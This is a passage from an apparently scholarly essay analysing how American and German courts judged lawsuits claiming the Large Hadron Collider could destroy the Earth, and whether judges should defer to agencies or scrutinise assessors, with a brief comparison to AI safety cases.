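Lawyers who commented on the ruling found it conventional but narrow. Legal Planet's *Can NEPA save the world?* (2009), a post on an environmental-law blog, considered it consistent with earlier Ninth Circuit decisions, but noted that no clear rule sets how much federal participation is enough. Cuniberti (2008), in *Jurisdiction to Prevent the End of the World*, was disappointed that the order rested entirely on the limits of federal jurisdiction. He pointed out that a state court might have had jurisdiction, and that a federal court might have had it on grounds the plaintiffs never raised, such as that they were suing the federal government.

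Even a victory would have brought the plaintiffs little. As Johnson explains, NEPA could only have forced a pause while an agency prepared its statement. The Supreme Court has held that the law forbids "uninformed" decisions but not "unwise" ones, and Legal Planet thought the LSAG report had already made decisions about the collider well informed on black holes. The blog gives the lawsuit and its publicity some of the credit for that report, but the dates don't fit this very well. Wagner's own affidavit reproduces an October 2007 letter in which CERN said it had set up the expert group earlier that year. That was months before he sued in Hawaii, although he and other critics had been writing to CERN before then.

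### What the judge left undecided

The government also argued that Wagner and Sancho lacked standing because their feared injury was "conjectural or hypothetical", that the case was moot because no order from Gillmor could provide effective relief, and that the plaintiffs had sued too late. Any of these arguments could have ended the case, but she did not rule on them. At the hearing, she rejected the plaintiffs' claim based on Europe's precautionary principle because the documents they cited were not part of American law.

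Gillmor ended by writing that the lawsuit "reflects disagreement among scientists" on a complex matter that concerned "more than just the physicists". Congress had provided more than $500 million for the collider, she noted, but its purpose in passing NEPA was not to have this debate take place in federal court. She quoted the Supreme Court's 1983 statement that the political process is the proper forum for policy disagreements.

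Johnson observes that the judge did not disparage the merits of the claim. Her wording was arguably generous to the plaintiffs, since the brief she had just accepted described the same questions as answered. But it was not a finding that scientists were seriously divided. She had decided that she could not hear the case, so she had no reason to work out how many scientists were on each side. NBC News correctly reported in *Doomsday lawsuit dismissed* that she had not directly addressed the scientific issues.

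In 2011 and 2016, federal judges in Washington, D.C. cited *Sancho v. U.S. Dept. of Energy* (2008), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, on an issue it did decide, how to measure federal funding and control. Those later cases did not involve colliders.

### The appeal and the "credible threat of harm"

The plaintiffs' appeal mostly concerned American funding and control, the issues on which they had lost. NBC News' *Doomsday case back in court* reported that their brief argued that $531 million over more than 11 years, together with America's consultative role, amounted to a major federal action. They also wanted further hearings on the risks, and would accept only proof that the collider could not possibly destroy the Earth.

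Glashow, Wilczek and Wilson filed a second brief, partly because they thought the plaintiffs had misread the first one as supporting their case. According to *But the World Might Explode*, a summary by the Atlantic Legal Foundation, which represented the three scientists, they asked the appeal judges whether people can have standing when their claim is only a hypothesis "contradicted by all credible scientific evidence". This was closer to a request for a court's view of the physics than anything in Gillmor's order.

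In August 2010 three Ninth Circuit judges upheld the dismissal in a three-page, non-precedential memorandum. An appeal court may affirm a ruling for any reason that the record supports, and these judges ruled that Wagner lacked standing, a question Gillmor had left open. They did not say whether she had been right about NEPA. They wrote that injury requires a "credible threat of harm", not a "speculative fear of future harm", and that Wagner had at most alleged that the experiments had "potential adverse consequences". They added that even if he had shown an injury, the United States did not control CERN, so its failure to write an impact statement would not cause the Earth's destruction, and a ruling against it would not stop the collider.

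Press reports emphasized the first of these reasons. *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court*, in the particle-physics magazine Symmetry, and *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court* (Zyga, 2010) both reported that Wagner had failed to show a credible threat. That can reasonably be read as a verdict on the science. The death of everyone on Earth is a serious enough injury, so the judges must have found it too unlikely, and to do that they needed some idea of the odds. Wagner had claimed much more than a bare possibility, since his affidavit put the risk at 50%, but the judges evidently gave that figure no weight. They also reached the result that the physicists had asked for.

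The memorandum cites no scientific evidence. It does not mention the LSAG report, Strauss's declarations or the physicists' brief. The judges compared Wagner's allegations with a legal threshold and found that they fell short. A claimant who shows only that something terrible might happen will fall short of that threshold whatever the physics turns out to be. The judges could disregard Wagner's 50% figure without knowing any physics, because he had derived it from a lack of information.

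If the government's own experts had put the chance of disaster at one in a hundred, the judges could hardly have called Wagner's fear speculative, so their first reason did depend on the evidence. But he would still have lost, because the court had no power over CERN. The better reading is that the judges found Wagner's showing inadequate and did not endorse CERN's. If they made an assumption about the physics, they neither stated nor defended it, so the ruling is poor evidence that a court examined the safety report and found it sound.

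### The earlier suits over Brookhaven

Wagner had already lost his two suits against the Brookhaven collider, and neither court had ruled on the science. Cartlidge reports that the New York suit failed because Wagner was still pursuing the one in California, and that the California suit failed because the courts there had no jurisdiction over events in New York.

NBC News likewise says the Brookhaven challenges failed on narrow legal grounds, and neither account records a judge's opinion of the laboratory's safety review. The review by Jaffe and colleagues did not exist when Wagner first sued, in May 1999. Johnson dates it to 28 September 1999, before Wagner went to court in New York, but neither reason for dismissal required a judge to read it.

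## How the German courts and Strasbourg treated the safety reports

Wagner and Sancho named CERN as a defendant in Hawaii but never got it into court. European critics faced a more formal obstacle, CERN's legal immunity. CERN's member states, which include the collider's hosts, Switzerland and France, created it by treaty in 1953, and a 2004 protocol gives it immunity from their courts in its official activities. Gabriele Schröter tried to sue CERN directly in Zurich and failed in 2008. Immunity alone would have been enough to defeat her suit, regardless of how the judges assessed the risk from black holes.

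The critics could still bring a case against the member states. In late August 2008 three people, one each from Switzerland, Germany and Austria, complained to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg and asked it to halt the collider while it considered their case. Science 2.0's *Stop CERN Euro Court Action Slips And Slides Forward* reports that the court refused the halt within three days and gave no reasons. The applicants had criticised the LSAG report and attached Plaga's new paper, but the unexplained refusal doesn't show what the judges thought of either. Otto Rössler's theories featured prominently in the application. Some accounts list him as an applicant, though according to Science 2.0 he was not involved. A court spokeswoman expected the rest of the case to take several years, and it appears not to have produced a ruling on the safety reports.

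Schröter got further by suing her own government. Germany has a seat on CERN's council, where delegates of the member states set CERN's general direction, usually by simple majority. BreakingNews.ie's *Large Hadron Collider unlikely to cause apocalypse, court rules* describes her argument that Germany, as a member, had to get the collider's energy limited to a "harmless amount", meaning a level that older accelerators had already used.

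Even if the complainant had won, Germany would have had only one of twenty votes at CERN. The American appeal judges had treated a similar lack of control over CERN as a reason to reject Wagner's claim. The German constitutional judges left the point open, writing in paragraph 27 of their decision that they did not need to settle whether the state must protect people from an international organisation to which it belongs, because the complaint failed anyway. They therefore had to explain what was wrong with the complainant's warning, which no American judge had done.

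### How unlikely a catastrophe must be

The administrative courts in Cologne and Münster refused Schröter an emergency order in 2008. They thought the harm was too improbable, and they found that the government had identified and assessed the risk and made a decision within its discretion. They saw no sign that it had ignored a relevant scenario from the start.

Schröter challenged these rulings before the Bundesverfassungsgericht, Germany's constitutional court, as a violation of her right to life and physical integrity. She said that in the worst case the Earth had less than five years left, and that the government had to act until someone refuted the warning with empirical evidence. On 18 February 2010, a three-judge chamber declined to take up the complaint.

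German constitutional law requires the state to actively protect life. The judges explained in paragraph 11 that they find a breach of this duty only where the state has done nothing, or where its measures are wholly unsuitable or fall far short. Under paragraph 12, the greater the possible harm to life or health, the lower the probability at which the state has to act. If a scientific project might have a consequence of "apocalyptic" proportions, that outcome must be "practically excluded" according to the state of science and technology.

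In paragraph 13 the judges set out what the state has to do at different levels of doubt.

| What is in doubt | What the state must do |
|---|---|
| Within accepted science, people can reasonably doubt whether harm will occur | Make every effort to recognise dangers early, so that it can counter them |
| Catastrophic or apocalyptic harm could come about in a comprehensible way that scientists discuss or cannot completely rule out | Take suitable precautions, or hold back if it is itself involved in creating the risk |
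| Someone points to a hypothetical chain of events beyond any reasonable doubt of this kind | Nothing further, because this is residual risk |

Residual risk is the uncertainty that remains once the state has addressed all reasonable doubts. The judges held that every citizen has to bear it, since human knowledge is limited and nobody can rule out future harm with absolute certainty. They added in paragraph 14 that large experiments in basic research would hardly be possible if the state had to eliminate residual risk.

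Schröter lost because the court left the weighing of scientific opinion to the government and found that her warning did not amount to a reasonable doubt. Taken alone, though, these paragraphs seem to favor her. Plaga had described in a scientific paper how the collider could cause a disaster, other physicists had answered him, and Germany was helping to pay for the machine. A sympathetic judge could have put her case in the middle row of the table.

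### Who weighs the scientific evidence

Under paragraph 14, public authorities must exhaust the available sources of knowledge and carry out a risk analysis with an expert evaluation. If the responsible bodies have done this conscientiously, courts have no standards for replacing the result with their own, apart from considerations of practical reason.

In paragraphs 19 to 22, the Bundesverfassungsgericht applied this rule to the collider. It held that the Münster court had been right to check only the government's assessment. The government had to consider every tenable scientific finding, but it did not have to act on every opinion. The Bundesverfassungsgericht wrote that judges "cannot themselves decide" a scientific controversy, and that they have no grounds to object merely because mainstream scientists cannot disprove a purely theoretical opposing view. It reasoned that a stricter rule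 would make experiments impossible, because nuclear physicists always disagree about something.

The judges accepted that the mainstream view could be wrong. In paragraph 22 they borrowed a phrase from an earlier nuclear case, describing scientific knowledge as only ever the latest state of "unrefuted possible error". A government may still rely on such knowledge, and elected politicians are responsible for deciding which research to allow based on it.

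Schröter complained that the government had adopted the majority's view without examining it. The judges held that this complaint did not raise a proper constitutional issue, and added in paragraph 21 that the government had in any case assessed the risk. They gave thin support for this. They noted the lower courts' finding that the government considered a danger ruled out, and they summarised scientific opinion from the documents in the file without mentioning the LSAG report by name. They did not say who in the government had assessed the risk, what those people had read, or whether anyone independent of CERN had advised them.

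In the judges' defence, they were reviewing emergency rulings for constitutional errors, and establishing the facts was mainly the lower courts' job. But the duty to exhaust the sources of knowledge constrains a government only as far as courts check that it has done so, and these judges checked lightly.

German officials did have some material that CERN had not written. *Das LHC-Projekt am CERN* (Lübbert, 2008) examined the black-hole question for the German parliament's research service. Lübbert, who had trained as a physicist, finished the paper on 30 June and revised it on 5 September, three days before the Cologne court's first ruling. Germany's particle physicists had also responded to Rössler through their national committee, KET, in a statement dated 1 August, *Der LHC ist sicher* (2008). They said it was out of the question that the collider would produce black holes that swallow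 the Earth. Neither document shows what the government itself did, because the research service works for parliament and KET represents particle physicists, who had an obvious interest in seeing the collider run.

The constitutional judges' account of the physics, in paragraph 4, suggests they were wise not to rely on their own understanding of it. It gives the cosmic-ray argument in its simplest form and leaves out the difference in speed between natural and man-made black holes. The judges mentioned white dwarfs and neutron stars, but as a further reason, not as the answer to the problem this difference raises. The omission did not affect the outcome because the judges were reporting what most scientists thought, but it would have mattered a good deal if they had been deciding whether the argument worked.

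News reports made the court sound more emphatic about the science than it had been. *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) quotes the court as saying that in "the overwhelming scientific opinion" there was no danger. The word in the decision is *überwiegend*, which is closer to "predominant", and it appears in the background section, before the legal reasoning.

### What a warning has to contain

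Schröter lost mainly because she did not meet the substantiation requirement, under which a complainant must give a coherent, checkable account of how the harm would come about. She first had to show that there was a danger at all, and pointing to isolated warnings was not enough (paragraph 15). Some minimum standard was needed because officials could not otherwise tell the warnings they have to investigate from "irrelevant hypothetical prophecies" (paragraph 16).

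Above all, Schröter demanded that Germany restrain the collider until someone refuted the warning. The Bundesverfassungsgericht rejected this in paragraph 23 of its decision, holding that a person who has to substantiate a warning cannot do so by calling on the state to disprove it.

Her remaining arguments failed the test in paragraph 24, where the judges explained how a critic can raise a reasonable doubt in an advanced science. General distrust of the laws of physics is not enough. The critic must engage with counterexamples, meaning others' attempts to refute the claim, and argue at the level of the field. Any supporting assumptions must also be compatible with the field's established background knowledge.

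The judges found that Schröter's complaint fell short of this. It relied on a theorem that made no difference to the collider's safety. They did not name the theorem, but the description would fit Rössler's claim that black holes do not evaporate, because CERN's 2008 argument was designed to hold even if that claim is true. Schröter had also added ideas that the judges listed as "atto-quasar" and "superfluidity", but by her own account nobody had published these as science or worked them out even in outline.

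The superfluidity idea is an example of what worried the judges. Neutron stars were a problem for the critics, because dangerous black holes should have destroyed them. According to Science 2.0, Rössler answered that matter inside a neutron star is superfluid, meaning that it flows without friction, so a black hole would pass straight through. This might have been worth examining if someone had done the calculation. But it would have explained only why neutron stars survive, and CERN's case relied mainly on white dwarfs, so winning this argument would not have given Schröter an answer to the LSAG report.

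In paragraph 25 the judges objected that her reasoning was circular. She had predicted a disaster, then cited that prediction as evidence that the experiments were dangerous. Nobody could check such an account independently. If courts accepted it, the judges said, opponents could stop any research project by inventing a suitable warning.

The alleged threat to the Earth did not help the complainant's case either. The judges held in paragraph 26 that the size of the harm obliges the state to act only if a warning is substantiated. This reconciled the substantiation test with the sliding threshold in paragraph 12. A bigger disaster lowers the probability a complainant has to show, but she still needs a coherent argument that the disaster could happen.

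A better-prepared claimant might have passed the judges' test. Plaga's paper addressed CERN's latest argument in enough detail for Giddings and Mangano to check its calculations. That is roughly the kind of warning the judges were asking for, but their decision mentions nothing like it. Passing the test would not have won the case, because the government would only have had to consider the paper and could then have rejected it on the advice of other physicists.

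The rule about background knowledge is harder to defend, because a critic who has spotted a mistaken assumption shared by the whole field will do badly under it. A critic who had gone to court in 1999 with a warning about black holes would have contradicted what nearly everyone in the field believed, and might well have failed the test for that reason. Theorists changed their minds two years later. Judges may still have no better guide than what specialists currently accept.

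### The comparison with nuclear power

German constitutional judges had already dealt with catastrophic risk in decisions on the fast-breeder reactor at Kalkar in 1978 and the nuclear power station at Mülheim-Kärlich in 1979, so Schröter had reason to expect similar treatment. The phrase "practically excluded" comes from that line of cases, and the chamber cited the Kalkar decision when it applied the standard to apocalyptic harm.

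In paragraph 26, the Bundesverfassungsgericht explained why it refused Schröter's request by distinguishing her case from the nuclear cases. Everyone in those cases agreed that a reactor contains deadly radioactive material. They disagreed about whether engineers could keep it under control, so the state had a known hazard and a set of safeguards to regulate. Schröter was asking the state to remove a hazard that the government said did not exist and that she had not described coherently.

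The distinction is a sensible way to allocate effort. A regulator can ask how thick a containment wall should be or how often a cooling pump fails, but has no comparable question to ask about a black hole that most physicists think cannot exist in the form the critics fear. If every alleged hazard triggered the full nuclear standard, people with no evidence could place enormous burdens on research.

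The strict standard protects people only from dangers that specialists already recognise. The less anyone knows about a new technology, the harder it is for a claimant to show that a hazard exists, which she must do before the state has much duty to protect her. A claim about an AI system would meet the same difficulty unless its developer had already acknowledged the danger. The judges softened this a little by saying that public bodies have a heightened responsibility when they enter unexplored territory and should gather as much information as possible before deciding. But that responsibility falls on the government, and the judges had shown that they would require little proof that the government had met it.

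### Cologne and the safety conference

The chamber's decision ended only the emergency proceedings. Schröter's main claim came before the Cologne administrative court at the January 2011 hearing, where Rössler argued with two scientists. They are the only specialists known to have spoken there, and all three had already taken a side. LHC Safety Review described the two scientists as representing CERN, but the defendant was the Federal Republic of Germany, and CERN was not a party to the case. A passage from the written judgment, which readers quoted in the comments under a Lifeboat Foundation post, confirms that Rössler attended and renewed the demand for a conference of experts.

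In another Lifeboat Foundation post, Rössler wrote that the court had made a request "identical" to his own for a safety conference. He based this on the presiding judge's mild remark that such a conference should be possible, which the judge dictated into the hearing record as the court's opinion. In paragraph 88 of the written judgment, as the commenters quote it, the court called the conference a matter of political expediency for the government to decide and said it could not result from a court ruling.

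The two statements are compatible, because a judge can think a conference would be reasonable and also think that the law gives a court no power to order one. Rössler conceded, when a commenter challenged him on this in 2012, that the court had not "asked" for a conference, and said it had expressed an "opinion" in favour of one. Even that goes further than the words in the record. But the critics understandably took those words as encouragement, since a judge who thought the subject ridiculous probably would not have had them written down.

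Hans-Christian Ströbele, a member of the German parliament, asked the government whether it would convene the conference that the court had, as he put it, expressly suggested. Thomas Rachel, a junior minister at the federal research ministry, answered that it would not. In his reply, which the commenters also reproduced, he said the ministry had already assessed the risk comprehensively with internationally recognised scientists and had dealt in depth with Schröter's arguments. He also pointed out that the Cologne court had found no legal duty to hold a conference.

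This reply gives more detail about the government's assessment than the constitutional court's decision does, but it is only a few sentences long and does not name the scientists or indicate whether any of them were independent of CERN. A public conference would have shown how the majority answered the critics point by point, and would have cost very little compared with the collider. However, physicists had already replied to Plaga in writing, and some doubted that a meeting with Rössler would achieve anything.

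### The Münster ruling

The higher administrative court in Münster relied more openly on CERN's reports when it rejected Schröter's appeal in October 2012. Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says* quotes the justice ministry of North Rhine-Westphalia, where both administrative courts sit. The ministry wrote that, in view of the 2003 and 2008 reports, a hazard from the collider was impossible "according to the state of science". The quotation is a Google translation, and "impossible" may be too strong. The constitutional judges had used *ausgeschlossen* ("ruled out") when describing the government's view, and the ministry may well have used the same word.

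The phrase about the state of science resembles the standard in paragraph 12 of the 2010 decision. The Münster judges seem to have treated the two reports as enough to show that a catastrophe was practically excluded, unless Schröter gave them a reason to doubt the reports. *German woman fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* quotes their conclusion that she had not done so.

That gave a lot of weight to documents from the collider's own operator. The 2008 report was also much better evidence than the 2003 one, whose argument depended on black holes evaporating, but the ministry cited them together as if they were equally good. It is not clear from the press accounts whether the judges distinguished between them.

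Schröter did make one testable prediction, that in the worst case the Earth had less than five years left. The Münster court ruled before the five years were up, so it could not count the Earth's survival against her. They have long since passed, but as with Plaga's scenario, this counts against her timetable only if the collider trapped a black hole.

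## The view that judges should leave the science to legislatures and agencies

The German constitutional judges left the physics to their government, taking one side in a wider argument about whether courts should assess contested science. Judge Gillmor leaned toward the same view when she ended her order by pointing to the political process.

The argument for leaving the science to legislatures and agencies starts from the practical limits of courts. A federal judge in the United States may sentence a bank robber and hear a request to stop a particle accelerator on the same day, with a few law clerks and no scientists on staff. An agency can employ specialists who have worked on one kind of hazard for years, and it can revisit its decisions. If a government body had been in charge of the LHC's safety, it could have taken up Plaga's suggestion of raising the collision energy in steps and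 checked the results after each one. A court usually has to grant or deny a request based on the evidence the parties filed.

A long halt over an unfounded fear would also have wasted a great deal of money and physicists' time. Johnson reports that CERN's budget for 2014 was 1.1 billion Swiss francs and that more than 10,000 experimental physicists had some part in its work.

Every large project carries some risk, and deciding how much to accept is partly a matter of values. This view also holds that whoever decides should be accountable for the choice. Voters can remove politicians who choose badly, but they can't remove federal judges, who serve for life.

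### What American judges defer to

The best-known American statement of this view comes from a dispute over nuclear waste. Under NEPA, the environmental law that Wagner and Sancho relied on, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to consider what would happen to the waste from each reactor it licensed. It settled the question for all reactors by telling its licensing boards to assume that permanently buried waste would never leak. The commission conceded that this "zero release" assumption was uncertain, because water might reach the waste after a geological fault, a meteor strike or human digging. An appeals court rejected the assumption because it kept those uncertainties from affecting any licensing decision.

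The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling by eight votes to none in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc* (1983). Justice Sandra Day O'Connor gave three reasons. First, the commission had made the assumption for a limited purpose, not to choose a disposal site. Second, the assumption was one line in a table that was deliberately pessimistic elsewhere. For instance, the commission had assumed that all the radioactive gases in the spent fuel would escape before the repository was sealed. Third, the commission was making predictions in its own field "at the frontiers of science", where a reviewing court "must generally be at its most deferential".

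The third reason became famous. *Super Deference and Heightened Scrutiny* (Adler, 2021) describes judicial deference as arguably at its peak where agencies deal with scientific and highly technical matters. But O'Connor's opinion gives agencies less freedom than the third reason alone suggests. The commission had disclosed the uncertainties and explained why it thought they would not change any licensing decision, and its staff had modelled how contaminated water would spread. No party seriously disputed that the assumption was more likely to be right than wrong. The commission had also revised its rule twice since 1974, adding supporting material each time, though the numbers in the table hardly changed.

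Elliott (2021) calls the idea of extra deference at the "frontiers of science" incoherent and the phrase a mere metaphor, and points out that nobody had briefed or argued a change in the standard of review. A practical worry is that an agency's experts have the least experience to go on at the frontier, so their advantage over outsiders may be smaller than usual, though their advantage over a judge is still large.

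Two recent decisions changed the American position. From 1984, under the Chevron doctrine, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute even when they would have read it differently. The U.S. Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means.

*Loper Bright* did not change how judges review agencies' findings of fact. The majority noted that the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law that governs such lawsuits, requires judges to review agencies' factfinding and policymaking deferentially. A statute can also leave a choice to an agency, in which case the judge determines the limits of that choice and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them. So a judge today would decide independently whether a statute covers a collider, but would mostly defer to an agency on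 whether the collider is dangerous.

The 2025 decision was about an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The Surface Transportation Board had approved it after publishing an environmental impact statement of more than 3,600 pages, which did not fully analyse the extra drilling and refining the line would bring about. An appeals court cancelled the approval, and the Supreme Court reversed that ruling. According to the Harvard Law Review's comment on the case, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the majority reasoned that how detailed a statement must be is mainly a question of fact, on which courts owe the agency "substantial deference". It also held that the board did not have to study separate projects it does not regulate, and that a court need not cancel an approval over a flawed statement unless there is reason to think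 a fuller one might have led the agency to refuse.

Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025), a commentary on the ruling, finds that the decision goes beyond *Baltimore Gas*. The earlier case supported heightened deference on matters such as scientific predictions. The new ruling extends that deference to almost every choice an agency makes in an impact statement, including what to leave out. The commentary still expects judges to step in when an agency has missed something major or acted in bad faith. Three justices reached the same result without the new deference, so the railway would probably have won anyway.

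*Seven County* also blurs the line that *Loper Bright* drew between law and fact. The majority said that the meaning of "detailed" was a question of law, but then deferred to the board on whether its statement was detailed enough. The Harvard Law Review comment warns that the justices can now set the level of deference one statute at a time, and Bendisz (2026) finds the emphasis on deference hard to square with *Loper Bright* at first sight. Under the ruling, even if a plaintiff like Wagner persuaded a judge that NEPA applied to a collider, the agency would have wide freedom to decide how much to write about black holes.

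### The Cassini launch

In October 1997 another judge in the Honolulu court where Wagner and Sancho later sued had to rule on a danger that everyone accepted was real. NASA was about to launch Cassini, a probe to Saturn powered by 72 pounds of plutonium-238. Campaigners from Hawaii and Florida feared that an accident might scatter plutonium through the atmosphere, either at launch or in August 1999, when the probe would pass the Earth again to gain speed. They sued on 7 October, six days before the scheduled launch, and Judge David Ezra heard the case on 10 October.

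In *Hawaii County Green Party v. Clinton* (U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, 1997), the plaintiffs argued that NASA had manipulated its results to predict the smallest possible effects. They also said that NASA had grossly underestimated the chance of the accident that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, so its figures for Cassini were unreliable guesswork too.

Ezra refused to stop the launch. He wrote that he was not entitled to "second guess the expertise of the federal agency" and could ask only whether NASA had considered everything it had to. NASA had published an impact statement in 1995 and a supplement in 1997, and he found that the agency had given the consequences the "hard look" that NEPA requires. He then weighed the harm from launching against the harm from waiting, using the government's figures.

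| Consequence | Government's figure |
|---|---|
| Cancer deaths from a launch-pad accident | 1 in 100,000 |
| Cancer deaths from an accidental re-entry | 1 in 1 million |
| Cost to NASA of each day's delay | $1 million |
| Cost to the Air Force of each day's delay | $50,000 to $100,000 |
| Scientific results lost if Cassini missed its main launch period | 1 to 2% |

Ezra also gave weight to the danger of leaving a fuelled rocket on the pad with plutonium aboard. That was probably the government's best point, because the cost of a delay was small compared with the cost of the mission. The plaintiffs had asked for a delay until 23 October, which would have cost about $11 million at those rates, and the United States had already spent some $3.3 billion on the mission.

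Ezra did not explain in his order whether "1 in 100,000" was the chance that anybody would die or the chance that one particular person would, which are very different risks. He also did not really answer the point about Challenger, observing only that the plaintiffs had said a lot about earlier missions and very little about how NASA had reached its decision on this one. The ruling was defensible for a judge with four days to decide, but he relied on the figures without establishing what they measured.

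Ezra looked more closely at a complaint that he could follow. Wind and a software fault delayed the launch by two days, and the plaintiffs returned to court with news that a grand jury had issued an indictment over substandard parts, some of which had gone into the rocket and the probe. The government showed that it had known about the problem for two years, tested the parts and replaced the bad ones. Ezra wrote that "this would be a different case" if the government had been unable to show that the mission was safe despite those parts. Cassini took off on 15 October.

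A judge could not have made the same comparison for the LHC. As Johnson points out, physicists published no probability for a black-hole disaster there and rarely tried to put a value on the benefits. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge who discussed collider risks in *Catastrophe* (2004), noted that the lack of a value for the benefits helps colliders' defenders. They readily admit that particle physics earns no return, so a critic who wants to prove that the costs exceed the benefits has nothing to compare the costs with.

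### Whose assessment a court would accept

Leaving the science to an accountable public body makes sense only if such a body has assessed it. The commission in the nuclear-waste case was judging other people's reactors, while NASA was judging its own mission in the Cassini case. The launch also needed approval from the White House, the only approval from outside NASA, but Ezra held that he could not review that decision because the President is not an agency under NEPA.

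Johnson (2016) argues in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* that American law places surprisingly few constraints on federal agencies that carry out risky research themselves. It leaves them to decide whether the risk is acceptable, even when the research might kill millions of people. *Baltimore Gas* does not obviously justify deference in that situation, because an agency judging its own experiment has none of the distance that a regulator has from the company whose plant it licenses.

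The case for deference was weaker still for the collider. No American agency had prepared an impact statement, and the German government did not name the scientists behind its own assessment. CERN's Scientific Policy Committee reviewed the LSAG report, and Johnson notes that the committee went further than the report itself by calling the work "proof" that the collider was safe. But the committee was part of CERN, which was about to switch the machine on, so a court that deferred would mostly have been deferring to the operator.

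Elected politicians had not clearly accepted the risk either, since the United States agreed to help pay for the collider four years before theorists showed that it might make black holes.

Even an agency's assessment may be less independent than it seems. Wendy Wagner (2026), a University of Texas law professor (not the collider plaintiff), writes that political officials control the outside scientific review of American agencies' work and choose the reviewers, often without disclosing or documenting what they did.

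Supporters of deference can reply that if nobody suitable has assessed a risk, the legislature should create a body to do it. In *Catastrophe*, Posner proposed a federal board that would review research projects in fields such as high-energy physics and forbid any that posed an undue risk to human survival. A judge could then review a public decision made by someone other than the operator. The board would still need advice from particle physicists, many of whom have ties to CERN, but it would not be running the experiment. Johnson's 2016 article, published twelve years after *Catastrophe*, still describes the lack of such a board.

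Judges could also address the gap without a new board. They could send the question back, refuse to defer until some public authority had made its own assessment, and then defer to that assessment. They would not have to evaluate the physics. This approach suits a government project like Cassini much better than the LHC, which no American agency had the power to stop.

### Where no agency licenses the activity

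In late 2026, developers release most AI models to the public without a licence from any agency, and American AI statutes rely largely on what developers disclose about their own precautions. If judges should leave the science to agencies, it is not obvious what they should do when no agency is responsible for evaluating it.

A judge could treat the legislature's silence as permission and dismiss the case. The developer's safety case would then stand without examination by any public body, and courts would look least closely at the activities that officials supervise least. Some supporters of deference might accept that because they think only a legislature should decide whether to restrict a new technology.

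American law does not require this result, though. The decisions from *Baltimore Gas* to *Seven County* protect the judgments of government agencies, and a private company is not entitled to the same treatment for its opinion of its own product. Courts have also stopped dangerous private activity without waiting for a regulator. In a 1946 case that Johnson cites, a federal appeals court overturned a refusal to halt coal mining that threatened to make railway tracks subside, declaring that a court asked for such an order "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". The judges did not think they needed an agency's opinion before acting, although their rule, taken literally, would rule out most of modern industry, and a sinking railway track is much easier to understand than a neural network.

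The practical limits on judges are still a good argument for Congress to give an agency the task of assessing safety cases. If Congress did, judges would decide for themselves how far the agency's powers over AI extended, as *Loper Bright* requires, and would mostly defer to its findings on whether a particular model was safe. They would still have to check that the agency's officials had examined the developer's safety case and not merely filed it.

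## The view that judges should examine the assessors and their process

A judge can defer to a public body only if that body has assessed the risk, but most of the published safety work on the LHC came from CERN or people connected with it. Johnson argued that a judge in this position could still reach a fair decision without checking the physics.

The approach comes from accident investigations. The space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003 after foam from its fuel tank punctured its heat shield, but the official investigators concluded that NASA's organizational culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam". Judges may not understand heat shields, but they often deal with people who ignored warnings or had something to gain.

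Johnson therefore gave judges four questions to ask. Could the theory behind the safety assurance be wrong? Could the people who applied it have made mistakes? Were they too ready to believe good news or too slow to notice bad news? Did they have a stake in the answer? A serious enough concern on any one of these questions could justify halting the experiment.

Johnson had in mind a request for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that keeps things as they are until a trial. Some American courts grant one when the plaintiff has raised "serious questions" and would suffer far more from a refusal than the defendant would from the order. Under that test, a judge could grant the injunction without finding that the LHC was dangerous.

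### The theory and the work

Johnson argues that judges should ask how long a theory has lasted and whether specialists are still arguing about it in print. He rejects the broader argument that an experiment should be stopped because scientists have been badly wrong before, since that could stop any experiment and would discredit every scientific claim, including the critics' own. By Johnson's test, the physics of microscopic black holes looked unsettled in 2008. Physicists had changed their main safety argument twice in nine years, and John Ellis, a member of the LSAG, called it "a fast moving subject" in a talk at CERN.

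A judge can check dates and count papers, but can't tell from either whether a dispute affects the conclusion. Doubts about Hawking radiation undermined CERN's 2003 report but weakened the 2008 argument much less, because it no longer depended on Hawking radiation. To see this difference, a judge has to understand how each argument's conclusion depends on its premises, but doesn't have to understand the equations.

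People can also misapply a sound theory. Johnson's main example is Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. More than half of the lithium in the bomb was lithium-7, and the designers left its reactions out of their model. The lithium-7 did react, and the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted five. Fallout killed a member of a Japanese fishing crew outside the area the navy had closed.

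Physicists had made mistakes about collider safety too. Three CERN theorists concluded that Brookhaven's collider, RHIC, could run safely for 500 million years. Adrian Kent pointed out that their calculation showed only that the Earth would probably survive the start of such a run, and was consistent with a high chance of destruction later. Jaffe and colleagues first wrote that, under one set of assumptions, the chance of catastrophe was at most one in 5,000, and that this left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, they thanked him, lowered the limit to one in 50,000, and said they would not decide what risk was acceptable.

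The figure of one in 5,000 was an upper limit, and the real risk might have been far lower. Johnson explains this about such figures in the later book chapter, but the article treats one in 5,000 as a risk that these physicists were content to run. Most people would still not call that limit comfortable.

The chapter also describes a simpler mistake in building the LHC. In 2007 a magnet supplied by Fermilab exploded during a test. The designers had overlooked what Fermilab's director called a "very simple balance of forces", and four engineering reviews between 1998 and 2002 had missed the problem.

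Johnson identified no error in the 2008 black-hole argument, but suggested where one might be. Giddings and Mangano relied on eight white dwarfs, and for five of them they cited a single astronomy paper from 2007. Astronomers had not known that anyone would use their observations to judge the safety of a machine. Even if that paper were wrong, three stars would remain, and Mangano told a conference in Oxford that even one such star would have had less than a 10⁻⁴⁰ chance of surviving if the LHC could make dangerous black holes. That figure assumes that the rest of the argument is right.

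Johnson also notes that Giddings and Mangano assumed that a black hole would absorb only protons and neutrons. Electrons make up less than a thousandth of the mass of ordinary matter, so leaving them out probably makes little difference. Johnson wants courts to weigh a paper's assumptions "in bulk", but a judge who did that would count this harmless simplification alongside any dangerous ones. A single bad assumption can make a prediction wrong, as it did for the yield of the Castle Bravo nuclear test.

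### The people who did the work

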